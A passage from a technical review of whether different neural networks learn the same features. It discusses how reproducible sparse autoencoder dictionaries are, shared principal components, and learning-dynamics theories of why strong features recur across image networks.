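| Penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The penalty gives the most reproducible dictionary and the worst reconstruction. But JumpReLU explains as much variance as the last TopK version with a third as many unstable directions, so better reconstruction doesn't always require more instability. Longer training reduces instability, but in the main TopK setting the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

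This check is needed even when a feature has a readable description. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable directions, but automatically generated descriptions of them could still score well.

### Unstable directions in a stable subspace

Unstable directions may still lie in a reproducible subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions of each dictionary concentrate in a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and that this subspace is similar from seed to seed. Its leading directions in one dictionary capture the unstable directions of another almost as well as that other dictionary's own leading directions do. The comparison with the dictionary's own directions is important because the unstable directions effectively fill about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and two unrelated subspaces of that size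 would overlap a good deal by chance.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built an artificial case with 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Sparse autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. A feature in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, even though the autoencoders recovered the plane itself fairly well. This is the same problem as with the axes rotated by 45 degrees, but within a single network. The result shows that such crowding is enough to make directions unstable, though, as they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that every unstable direction in a real model arises this way.

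Losing the unstable directions would do little harm in GPT-2. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable directions as stable ones, and removing the unstable ones still degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) take a more optimistic view of these dictionaries. They assume that a model builds every representation from a few entries in a fixed list of features, and prove that under certain conditions larger dictionaries recover more of this list, starting with the most common features. They tested this on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up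 to 131,072 directions. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal components, the share was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

These results are easier to reconcile than they look. Peng and colleagues varied the dictionary size and the training text, while Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed, and both found that frequent features are the most reproducible. The proof also requires that small groups of features never nearly cancel each other out. Twenty features in one plane violate this condition, since any three of them are linearly dependent. It is still unknown how much of a real network is crowded in this way.

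Image dictionaries seem to have the same problem, since Gerasimov and colleagues cite a method developed for large vision models that makes dictionaries more stable, though the shares may well differ. Anyone comparing two image networks through sparse autoencoders should train at least two autoencoders per network and first measure the match within each network. If that match is 75%, a 70% match between the networks is close to the most one could expect. Both figures should come from the correlation of activations over the probe images, not from cosines between directions, because directions from different networks lie in different spaces.

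### Other images and other sets of networks

A similarity score can pass all these checks and still hold only for one kind of image. In the clearest example, deep-layer similarity dropped on the 17 altered image sets of Kapoor and colleagues. It also dropped with two networks trained without labels. The link between similarity and accuracy across these sets was weak in the first layer and grew stronger with depth.

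Kapoor and colleagues suggest that deep layers encode features specific to the training task, which respond unpredictably to unfamiliar pictures. But part of the drop may occur simply because the altered sets cover only 16 broad categories, such as bears and clocks, whereas ImageNet has 1,000. With fewer categories, there is less variance between them that deep layers could share. Unaltered photographs of the same 16 categories would be a fairer baseline. The number of categories is a less plausible explanation for the link with accuracy, because all 17 sets have the same categories.

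Less drastic changes to the images affect the results less. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis with ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. The new ranking of networks by average universality correlated at 0.81 with the original ranking.

A universality score also depends on which other networks are in the set. If a third of them are closely related, a feature peculiar to that group will look widespread. Mahner and colleagues checked this by scoring each network only against networks from other architecture classes, and the new scores still correlated at 0.83 with the originals. Random subsets of 32 networks gave nearly the same ranking as the full 162, with a median correlation of 0.97, but this is a weaker test because the subsets contain the same mix of related networks.

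### Checklist

| Check | Error it catches | Sign of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle whole images and repeat the matching | Lucky matches among many candidates | Shuffled scores come close to the real one |
| Choose partners on some images, score them on others | Luck within the score itself | The score drops on the new images |
| Leave out the images with the longest activation vectors | A few dominant images | The score changes sharply |
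| Score untrained networks, pixels and noise against the trained networks | Similarity due to images or architecture | The controls score nearly as high as trained networks |
| Repeat the feature extraction on one network | Unreliable extraction | Runs on one network differ as much as networks do |
| Change the probe images and leave out related networks | A result tied to one collection or family | The scores or rankings change |

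## Which features recur across networks

Two networks can pass all of these checks and still share only some of their features. Researchers often describe the shared ones as the "top" or "strongest" features. Whether this is informative depends on how they ranked the features.

### Three meanings of "top"

A feature may rank first because it carries the most variance, as the first principal component does, or because it has the best match in another network, like the units at the start of a sorted matching curve. It may also rank first because the network depends on it most. Dependence is measured by removing the feature and seeing how much this changes the network's output or its *similarity structure*, the table of similarities between every pair of probe images.

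These rankings can disagree. A unit that fires only on lighthouses has little variance over a general photo collection, but without it the network might miss every lighthouse. Rescaling a ReLU unit can also move it up the variance ranking without affecting the output.

Ranking features by how well they match across networks can't support the claim that top features recur, because it makes the claim true by definition. Suppose a layer has 100 units whose best correlations with units in another network are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The ten best-matched units then average about 0.95, regardless of what they encode or how little the network depends on them. Testing the claim requires ranking features without using the second network, for example by their variance in the first network, and then measuring how well they match.

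Ranking features by how well they match across networks is fine for finding out what the shared features encode, as long as the matching score is not used to judge their content.

### A few shared components among many

Chen and Bonner measured the strength of a component separately from how well it matched other networks. They computed the principal components of each layer from 72,128 photographs and scored them on 872 others. They predicted each component from all of another network's sampled layers at once and tested the regression on images left out of the fit. The component's universality score is the median correlation across the other networks. They did this for three sets of trained networks.

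| What varies | Networks | Components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 20 copies of ResNet-18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet | 36,596 |
| Architecture | 19 convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers (built from fully connected layers), all trained to classify ImageNet | 149,743 |
| Training task | 9 copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet pictures for tasks such as naming objects, detecting rotations and solving jigsaw puzzles | 43,132 |

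The results were similar in all three sets. Most components scored close to 0, meaning they were peculiar to one network, and a small subset scored very high. Since this happened even when only the seed varied, differences in architecture or task aren't necessary to explain why most components don't recur. Chen and Bonner suggest that the idiosyncratic components could be leftovers from the random starting weights, or strategies that arose in only one training run.

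Chen and Bonner kept every component, however weak, and counted them all equally, so their finding that most components are idiosyncratic does not imply that most of the representation is idiosyncratic. Suppose a layer has 512 components and the variance of the k-th is proportional to 1/k. The first ten are only 2% of the components but account for 43% of the variance. If only those ten recurred, 98% of the components would be idiosyncratic, but the networks would share nearly half of their variance.

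Chen and Bonner found highly universal components at every depth, including the deepest layers they sampled, whereas in the AlexNet results, units in deeper layers were much less likely to have a partner. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Chen and Bonner's regression can combine any units from any sampled layer of the other network. A feature therefore still scores well if the other network spreads it over many units or computes it a few layers earlier. Taking each unit's maximum over positions also removes any differences in the feature's position in the image.

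The shared components are also the ones that best match human vision. Chen and Bonner predicted each component from brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs. A component's universality correlated with how well the scans predicted it, at 0.61 when seeds varied, 0.65 when architectures varied and 0.68 when tasks varied. Controlling for the components' variance rank reduced the correlations to 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32. So much of the link, but not all of it, exists because universal components tend to have high variance.

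When each trained network was reduced to its ten or even five most universal components, the networks' overall similarity to the brain didn't fall, and even rose slightly. A handful of components is therefore enough for that comparison, though the networks may need more to do their own tasks.

### Are the strong components the shared ones?

High-variance components usually recur across networks, but there are exceptions. Chen and Bonner compared the universality scores of components in three bands of variance rank, the first of which was the top ten. High-variance components typically scored high, but scores varied widely within every band, and some of the top ten scored as low as components in the third band. Chen and Bonner also cite evidence that some modern architectures and self-supervised objectives (training tasks that need no human labels) produce leading components that are highly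 idiosyncratic. Anyone who finds a high-variance component in one network therefore still has to check whether other networks have it.

*Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) makes a stricter version of the claim. They compared classifiers, self-supervised networks and autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input) on small labelled images. For each network, they took the strongest direction in the last layer of features and listed every image's value along it. The angle between two networks' lists was around 10 degrees for most pairs, a cosine above 0.985. They found no such agreement for the second to sixth directions.

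Both halves of this result call for caution because the method section doesn't mention subtracting each unit's mean. Without that step, the strongest direction mostly reflects the average activation, especially in a ReLU layer, where no activation is negative. If the values in each list vary by only about 12% around a positive mean, two unrelated lists have a cosine of 0.985. Liu and colleagues checked that the values in a list aren't all identical, but that doesn't rule out this effect. However, the angles were often 70 to 80 degrees early in training, so near-perfect agreement isn't automatic. Repeating the analysis with the means subtracted would show whether they explain the agreement.

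The failure of the second to sixth directions is weak evidence that networks don't share them. When several directions have similar variance, small differences between training runs can change their order or mix them together, as in the rotated-axes example. Kornblith and colleagues found a shared subspace of about ten dimensions in their CIFAR-10 networks, as we would expect if the networks share the subspace but not its individual axes.

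*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* also finds more than one shared direction, by comparing weights instead of activations. Each filter in a convolutional layer has a small spatial pattern of weights for every input channel. Guth and Ménard computed the principal components of these patterns in VGG-type networks. From the second layer on, the same few smooth patterns were the leading components at nearly every depth, for filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, and on three image datasets. They then built a network whose spatial filters were fixed to five of these patterns and their negatives, so that training could only change how the channels combine. This network recovered most of the original performance.

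How channels combine is harder to compare, because each layer's weights depend on the arbitrary axes of the previous layer. Guth and Ménard rotated one network's activations to fit the other's, then applied the same rotation to the next layer's weights and compared the two networks' strongest weight directions. These were very similar for two ImageNet networks that differed only in seed. They were also similar for networks trained on separate sets of classes, though less so in deeper layers.

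In two CIFAR-10 networks, the matching directions accounted for almost all of the accuracy. This is unusually direct evidence that the same directions can be strong, shared across networks and important for the output. Similarly, in the SVCCA experiment by Raghu and colleagues, a small number of shared directions were enough for nearly full accuracy. But both results come from convolutional networks trained on tiny images, and neither has been repeated on a varied set of modern networks at full resolution.

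### Fifty dimensions per network

Mahner and colleagues looked for shared features in a different way and found almost no link with strength. For each of their 162 networks, they began with a table S of similarities between the 22,248 photographs. The entry for images i and j is

S(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the network's responses to the two images and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then looked for the table of weights W, with no negative entries, for which WWᵀ is as close as possible to S. Its 50 columns are the network's dimensions. Two images count as similar if they have large weights on the same dimensions. Because no weight can be negative, dimensions can only add similarity and never cancel each other out, which tends to produce groups of images that people can recognise, such as food or animals.

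After correction for chance, the 8,100 universality scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. In 80% of the networks, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter. The maximum of 0.54 is an average of squared cosines, which makes it look low next to Chen and Bonner's highest scores. Squaring alone would turn a cosine of 0.73 into 0.53.

Mahner and colleagues measured how much a network's similarity structure depends on a dimension by removing that dimension and recording how much less of the variance in S the remaining ones explained. They call this drop the dimension's reconstruction importance. Its correlation with universality was 0.01 across all dimensions, and the median was 0.08 when they calculated the correlation separately for each network. Dimensions that recur in many networks therefore contribute about as much to a network's similarity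 structure as dimensions that don't.

### How both results can hold

Chen and Bonner found that strong components are usually shared, while Mahner and colleagues found that important dimensions are no more likely to be shared than unimportant ones. Both can be true of the same pair of networks, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose the probe images show dogs, cats, cars and trucks in equal numbers, and half the cars and half the trucks are red. Both networks separate animals from vehicles by a wide margin and dogs from cats by a narrow one. Among the vehicles, the first network separates cars from trucks, and the second separates red vehicles from blue ones. With a wide margin of 4 units and a narrow margin of 2, the first network's features are as follows.

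| Feature of the first network | Strength | Match in the second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Uncorrelated directions** | Share of variance | Correlation |
| Animals against vehicles | 80% | 1 |
| Dogs against cats | 10% | 1 |
| Cars against trucks | 10% | 0 |
| **Non-negative dimensions** | Share of similarity structure | Squared cosine |
| Dogs | 25% | 1 |
| Cats | 25% | 1 |
| Cars | 25% | 0.25 |
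| Trucks | 25% | 0.25 |

In the upper half, the strongest direction is shared and the only unshared one is weak. The lower half assumes that only images in the same group count as similar. Its four dimensions are equally important, so importance can't predict which of them recur. The broad contrast between animals and vehicles has no dimension of its own, because the decomposition divides it among the four groups.

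The choice of σ probably brings the real analysis closer to the lower half of the table. Mahner and colleagues set σ separately for each network, usually at 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance between images. Two images at the median distance then have a similarity of only 0.04 to 0.14, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 for two images at half that distance. S therefore mostly reflects which images are close neighbours, and less weight goes to the broad contrasts that account for much of a principal component's variance.

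The definition of strength alone does not explain the disagreement. Suppose we measured similarity between images as linear CKA does and used principal components as the dimensions. Removing a component with variance λ would then lower the explained variance in the similarity table in proportion to λ², so ranking components by reconstruction importance would give the same order as ranking them by variance. The two measures can disagree only because Mahner and colleagues used a different similarity function and a different decomposition.

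The range of strengths each study covered may also matter. Chen and Bonner's components run from the strongest in a layer to hundreds of very weak ones, and most of the idiosyncratic components could be among the weak ones. Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per network, so they may never have extracted the weak features that would produce a correlation between strength and recurrence by failing to recur. Scores vary widely within each of Chen and Bonner's rank bands, which suggests that the correlation is much weaker among features of similar strength.

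The choice of layer is a less likely explanation. Mahner and colleagues used only the second-to-last layer, but Chen and Bonner sampled layers throughout each network and found a similar distribution of scores in all of them.

The matching rule also seems to matter little for the universality scores. When Chen and Bonner replaced regression with one-to-one mapping, the pattern of scores across components was highly consistent with the original. When Mahner and colleagues allowed several dimensions to share a partner, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.978, even though 43% of the possible partners were never chosen. Their scores from a regression correlated with the original ones at 0.82. However, two sets of scores that correlate at 0.82 can still differ in how they relate to importance. If one set correlates with importance at 0.01, the other could correlate with it at up to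 0.58.

### An analysis that would decide between the reasons

Applying both methods to the same networks, layer and images would show which of these differences matters. Mahner and colleagues have already published their dimensions for all 162 networks. One would still need to compute the first 50 principal components of the same second-to-last layers, match them one to one and score them with squared correlations. One would then correlate each component's variance with its universality score within each network.

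If this correlation is close to zero, the cause would be the range of strengths, the layer or the matching rule, not the decomposition. Adding the weaker components would test the range, and scoring the same components by regression would test the matching rule.

If the correlation is clearly positive, the similarity function or the non-negative decomposition must be responsible. To separate them, one could repeat the decomposition with a larger σ, so that distant images count for more. For a layer whose activations are never negative, one could also replace S with plain products of the responses, since these are never negative either. If importance then predicts universality, the emphasis on close neighbours had hidden the link. If it still doesn't, that is probably because the decomposition divides broad contrasts into many small groups. Mahner and colleagues found that a larger σ makes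 the decomposition less stable, so each version would need its own within-model ceiling.

My example makes the positive correlation look likely but can't establish it. The analysis should also include each feature's effect on the network's output, which neither study's measure of strength covers. A feature that hardly affects the similarity table may still determine which of two similar classes the network outputs. To measure this effect, one could remove each component or dimension from the layer's activations and count how many answers change.

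### What the shared features encode

The two studies agree much better on the content of shared features. Mahner and colleagues studied a sample of 1,059 dimensions that represented the full set of 8,100. For each dimension, they showed people the 64 images with the largest weights and asked what the images had in common. The possible answers were an object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither.

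Raters found nothing in common in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, they found a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance. Some dimensions were purely visual, such as those for colour or texture, and their share was about the same at all levels of universality. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a median of 67% choosing the majority label.

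A measure without human judgement points the same way. With 12 photographs in each object category, one can calculate how much of the variation in a dimension's weights lies between categories:

η² = variation between categories / total variation

η² is the share of the variation in a dimension's weights that lies between object categories. It equals 1 if all pictures within each category, such as cups, have the same weight. Across all dimensions, η² correlated with universality at 0.63. It was about 0.78 for the most universal tenth of dimensions and about 0.29 for the least universal tenth. Random weights would give about 0.08, so even the least universal dimensions follow object categories to some extent.

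Part of this link could come from unreliable extraction. A dimension that changes from run to run will probably match nothing in other networks and look meaningless to people. Repeating the analysis with only the dimensions that have a high within-model ceiling would show how much of the link remains.

Chen and Bonner reached a similar conclusion with principal components. They took the 100 most universal components from the second-to-last layers of the nine networks trained on different tasks. When they mapped the images using these components, images of people, sports, animals and food formed separate clusters. They then compared the similarities among the images with the similarities among their written captions. The correlation was 0.37 for the 100 most universal components and zero for the 100 least universal. It was 0.05 for the most universal components of untrained networks, which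 mainly encode coarse patterns of light and dark.

The content that networks share depends on depth. When Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis at three earlier points in the networks, the more universal dimensions were again easier to interpret, but fewer of them were about objects and concepts. Guth and Ménard's smooth spatial patterns are also shared, but they don't represent objects or concepts. The same patterns appeared, slightly distorted, in a network trained on random labels. The weak correlation between random-label and true-label networks concerns only how they combine channels. Guth and Ménard didn't try to identify what the individual combinations encode.

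*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) found single units that respond to the same visual concepts across classifiers, self-supervised networks and image generators. This was an early sign that networks don't need labels to learn such features. The search selects units by how well they match, so it can show that shared units exist, but not how much of a network is shared or whether the strongest units are.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder jointly on several vision networks, so that all of them use the same dictionary of directions. They report shared concepts ranging from colours and textures to object parts and whole objects. Mahner and colleagues point out that using one dictionary removes the need to match thousands of separately extracted features. But the training favours directions that serve several networks, so the dictionary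 may leave out features that only one network has. The method is therefore better suited to describing what networks share than to measuring how much they share.

### Which networks have the shared features

Mahner and colleagues averaged each network's 50 scores to see which design choices matter. Among 64 networks trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs, architecture accounted for an estimated 7% of the variance. This effect was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval reached 29%, so a moderate effect remains possible. Training on the larger ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K made no detectable difference either, but this comparison included only 12 networks.

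The training task did make a difference in the set of 25 networks that differ only in their visual task. All 25 had fairly low scores, with group averages from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 networks. Within this set, the networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest and the one trained to remove noise scored lowest. This is a reason not to read "universal" as "present in every network that processes images", since many of the 162 networks learned to classify objects.

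Both groups also studied four networks from a 2022 study that have the same design and training objective but were trained on different kinds of pictures, such as objects, places or faces. Chen and Bonner found that the four networks still share a subset of components, and that these are again the most similar to brain responses. Mahner and colleagues found that the network trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, about half that of the networks trained on varied objects. The findings are compatible because the face network can have some of the common features and lack many others.

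Universality can also increase after the main training. Mahner and colleagues examined nine networks given extra training to match human judgements of which images are similar, and eight became more universal. The more universal half of a network's dimensions also predicts 42% of people's odd-one-out choices correctly, compared with 37% for the less universal half and 33% for guessing.

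## Why strong features tend to be learned by every network

High-variance components usually recur across networks, and similarity scores that favour strong directions don't fully account for this. The proposed explanations are the order in which networks learn features, the images, the architecture, the task, and noise in training.

### Training picks up strong modes first

A network without activation functions is simple enough to solve exactly. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the case with one hidden layer, where the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Such a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, but W₁ and W₂ multiply each other, so they don't change at a steady rate during training.

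Suppose each training input x comes with a desired output y, and the inputs are *whitened*, meaning uncorrelated and with equal variances. Gradient descent on the squared error then depends on the data only through the table of correlations between inputs and outputs,

C = Σ y xᵀ

where the sum runs over the training examples. A singular value decomposition splits C into *modes*. Each mode links a pattern in the input to a pattern in the output, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. One mode might link a blue upper half of the picture to the outputs for birds and aeroplanes.

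Let a be the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its output pattern. The network's response to the mode is ab, which should equal s. If the modes don't interfere with each other, and time is measured in units of the inverse learning rate, then

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product p = ab follows

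dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

At first p is tiny and hardly grows, because its growth is proportional to its size. Then it rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from p₀, it reaches half of s after a time of

ln(s/p₀ − 1) / 2s

The table shows three modes in two networks whose random starting weights give p₀ = 0.001 and p₀ = 0.002.

| Strength of mode | Time to half strength, first network | Learned at time 5, first network | Learned at time 5, second network |
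| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 96% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 5% | 9% |

C depends only on the images and desired outputs, so every network trained on the same data has the same modes to learn, with the same strengths, and learns them in the same order. If training stops at time 5, both networks have fully learned the strongest mode. The weakest mode is almost twice as large in the second network as in the first, because its size still depends on the random initial weights.

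The modes learned first also end up with the most variance in the hidden layer. When a equals b, the hidden layer's variance along a mode is proportional to a², which equals p, and p approaches the mode's strength s. But s depends on the desired outputs as well as the images, so a pattern that is prominent in the pixels but unrelated to the task has a strength of zero.

This theory can explain why networks share directions, but not why they share individual units. Each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, and in the solution by Saxe and colleagues these can be any set of perpendicular directions. Two networks would then match after a rotation, but nothing would make a unit in one resemble a unit in the other. If the layer is wide enough, every mode eventually reaches full strength, so the theory also depends on training stopping before then. If the layer has fewer units than there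 are modes, the network never learns the weak ones, because the only stable end point of training contains just the strongest modes that fit.

The simulations matter because real networks violate most of the assumptions. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights, and a nonlinear one with tanh activations, on 32 input patterns with 1,000 output features each. The formula described both reasonably well, though they caution that the match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues report that small starting weights, greater depth, noisier updates and penalties on large weights all strengthen the tendency to learn a few components first. They also describe a "lazy" regime in which very wide networks fit the data while their hidden representations hardly change. The order of learning can't explain shared hidden features in this regime,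 because the hidden layers learn almost none.

Some evidence now comes from a large image network. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, computed the principal components of the activations at the end of training, and projected the activations from each earlier epoch (one pass through the training images) onto them. High-variance components were almost fully developed after one epoch. Weaker ones converged gradually, some only in the final epochs. Individual units showed no such split into early and late, as one would expect if training acts on directions.

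The result fits the theory, but this conference abstract gives no figures, and small rotations late in training could produce part of the same pattern because the method favours strong components. Suppose a network had fully learned two components by an early epoch, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 0.01, but both were turned by 6 degrees from their final axes. The early and final activations would correlate at over 0.99 along the strong axis but at only 0.69 along the weak axis, because some of the strong component would leak into it.

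### Weak components turn more easily

The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Components of similar variance are easily mixed, as with Liu and colleagues' second to sixth directions, so a component is well determined only if its variance is clearly separated from the next component's.

Suppose two neighbouring components have variances λ₁ and λ₂, and a small difference between two networks adds a covariance e between them. The components then turn by an angle θ, where

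tan 2θ = 2e / (λ₁ − λ₂)

If the k-th component has variance 1/k, the gap between the first and second is 0.5, and the gap between the tenth and eleventh is about 0.009. A covariance of 0.01 between adjacent components turns the first by about 1 degree and the tenth by about 33 degrees.

Disturbances are usually smaller where there is less variance, but not by enough to make the weaker components as stable as the stronger ones. For example, computing the components from a random sample of 1,000 images produces covariance errors that shrink with the variances involved. For normally distributed activations, these errors would still typically turn the first component by about 3 degrees and the tenth by about 17.

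This kind of instability doesn't explain Chen and Bonner's 2025 results well, though. They predicted each component from all the sampled units of another network, so they could have predicted the tenth and eleventh components equally well even if that network mixed them differently. Their weak components must have been missing from the other networks or too faint to recover.

How easily components can be matched one by one depends on how far apart their variances are, rather than how large they are. If the two strongest components have nearly equal variances, they will be as hard to match individually as the weak ones. Strong components are usually easier to match because the gaps between variances tend to shrink as the variances do.

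### Image statistics leave their mark on the weights

In the linear theory, the labels help determine which features are strong, but they may not be necessary for this in the first layer. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) assigned labels to images at random, so the images could not be used to predict them. They proved that the first layer's weights then have the same principal directions as the images, or as filter-sized patches of the images if the layer is convolutional.

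The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and that the distribution of starting weights is the same in every direction. If the sign of one principal component is flipped in every image, the flipped images are as probable as the originals, and the labels are still random. The starting weights are also as probable after the same flip. Training therefore produces any set of weights as often as its flipped version. The covariance between the weight on this component and the weight on any other must then equal its own negative, so it is zero. If this holds for every component, the weights on different principal components are uncorrelated. The argument works for any learning rate, any number of classes and any design of the later layers.

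Before training, the result is trivial because the weights vary equally in all directions. Training makes these variances unequal. When Maennel and colleagues measured how widely the weights spread along each component of the data, the spread first rose with the component's standard deviation and then fell, so the strongest pattern in the pixels does not necessarily get the largest weights. They suggest, without proof, that larger components speed up learning, but that the very largest would dominate the others if training did not compensate.

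The effect also appeared with photographs, which aren't normally distributed, and with real labels, which aren't random. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the filters stayed close to the principal directions of the image patches whether the labels were random or true. Maennel and colleagues explain the result for true labels by arguing that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels is nearly independent of what the whole picture shows.

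They extended the idea to deeper layers by treating each layer's output as the images for the next. They built starting filters for three convolutional layers using only the covariances. After 100 training steps on real labels, this network classified 40% of test images correctly, compared with 31% for one that started with ordinary random filters. It did as well as a network that reused three layers trained on random labels, so a good part of what those layers gained from training was already in the image statistics. However, the experiment measured how quickly a network learns, which is only indirect evidence about similarity between networks.

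Image statistics convincingly explain the patterns that networks share in early layers. They don't explain why individual units match, because the theorem applies to the whole population of filters and the image directions are hard to recognise in any one filter. They also don't fully explain deep layers, where Guth and Ménard found that networks trained on true labels combine their channels very differently from networks trained on random labels.

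### Wide layers average out their randomness

Suppose both networks draw their units independently from the same distribution, for instance one set by the image statistics. The similarity between images x and x′ is then an average over the layer's n units,

(1/n) Σ hᵢ(x) hᵢ(x′)

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the same value in both networks as n grows, even if no unit has a counterpart.

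If the products have a standard deviation of 1, the averages in two networks with n units each typically differ by √(2/n), which is 0.14 for 96 units and 0.02 for 4,096. A pattern that raises the similarity of two images by 0.5 exceeds this random difference at either width, so it is detectable in both networks. A pattern that raises it by 0.05 exceeds the difference only at 4,096 units. As layers get wider, strong features therefore become common to all networks before weaker ones do.

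Simon and colleagues describe a related result for infinitely wide networks, where one can follow the population of units as a whole instead of tracking each unit. Ordinary image networks may not be wide enough for this, and their units don't train independently, because they all adjust to the same remaining errors. The averaging argument is safest for untrained networks, whose weights are drawn independently. It may explain some of the components that Chen and Bonner found in all 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18, but not why trained convolutional networks have units that match better than random mixtures do.

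### Networks settle on the same easy features

Often several features would help with a task, and two networks end up alike only if they learn the same ones. Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), used artificial pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours to study which features networks learn. They called a feature easy if a simple classifier could read it from the upper layers of an untrained network. Colour was the easiest, then shape, then texture.

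AlexNet and ResNet-50 were then trained on pictures in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. When the properties were colour and shape, the networks encoded colour much more clearly. When they were shape and texture, the networks encoded shape more clearly. These preferences followed the order found before training. In some cases, training even made the neglected feature harder to read out than it had been at the start.

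Networks can rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one, even when the easy feature predicts the label less reliably. In a separate experiment, small networks received lists of 32 binary digits with an easy feature in one half and a hard one in the other. A single weighted sum could extract the easy feature, but the hard one required combining inputs nonlinearly. When the easy feature predicted the label 80% of the time and the hard one 90%, the networks relied more on the easy one.

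Easy features were also more consistent between runs. Hermann and Lampinen measured how differently each network trained on the pictures responded to the two images in every pair, then correlated these measurements between networks.

| Networks compared | Correlation of tables |
| --- | --- |
| Two trained to name the shape | 0.624 |
| Two trained to name the texture | 0.408 |
| Two untrained | 0.619 |

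The untrained pair complicates the result, because training on shape left similarity almost unchanged from that baseline, while training on texture lowered it. Learning an easy feature may therefore preserve similarity that the networks already have, because it requires little change. A hard feature requires more change and can probably be computed in more ways. In the experiment with binary digits, networks that could rely only on the hard feature also differed much more from run to run.

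In the same experiment, the easy feature dominated the similarity score. Networks trained to report both the easy and the hard feature encoded both, but by that score they closely resembled networks trained on the easy feature alone.

A feature that is easy to read out may carry little variance. Ease and variance will tend to go together if training amplifies the features a network relies on, as it did here with the properties the networks had to name. But these are small artificial tasks, and nobody has ranked the features of an ImageNet network by ease to see whether the easy ones recur across networks.

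### Hard tasks may leave few solutions

Networks might also become alike because the task allows few solutions. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn this idea into theorems. They distinguish two ways that a layer's values before the activation function can match across two networks. In a *linear match*, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's values into the other's. In a *unit match*, each unit corresponds to a single unit in the other network, apart from reordering and rescaling. They call a unit match strong alignment, but "strong" here does not refer to a feature's variance.

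Their first theorem applies when two networks have a linear match in two adjacent layers. Every *used* unit in the earlier layer then has an exact counterpart in the other network. A ReLU unit counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's images and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight.

The rotated axes from the earlier example show why. Network A had units A1 and A2, and network B had (A1 + A2)/√2 and (A2 − A1)/√2. Before ReLU, a linear map matches the two sets of units perfectly. ReLU then puts a bend in A's activations where A1 or A2 is zero, and in B's where A1 + A2 or A2 − A1 is zero. The next layer takes weighted sums, which can't move a bend. If A's next layer uses A1, its values bend along the line A1 = 0. No weighted sum of B's activations bends there, so the next layers can't match linearly. For them to match, both networks need bends in the same places and therefore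 the same units.

Yamins and Nayebi define the difficulty of a task as the smallest number of units, m, that a network of a given design must use to reach a certain loss. In a layer with d units, the share with exact counterparts is then at least m/d. For example, if the layer has 100 units and the network must use at least 80 to reach that loss, at least 80 have exact counterparts.

This still assumes a linear match in two adjacent layers. Another of their theorems instead assumes that two networks of the same depth have a linear match in their final layer, and that every earlier layer is *minimal*, meaning roughly that it has no redundant units whose functions could be exchanged for others without changing the result. The earlier layers then have unit matches too, one after another back towards the input. Exceptions are possible, but they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of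 possible weights.

The theorem's conditions are far from ordinary practice. Large image networks usually have spare units, and Theiss and colleagues show how much freedom these units allow. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a linear match in the final layer, since two equally accurate classifiers can misclassify different images. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are minimal enough and whether training avoids the exceptional weights.

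They also prove a version for approximate matches, in which the share of well-matched units in a layer of width d is at least

1 − e² × (product of L² over the layers in between) / ((1 − θ)² × d)

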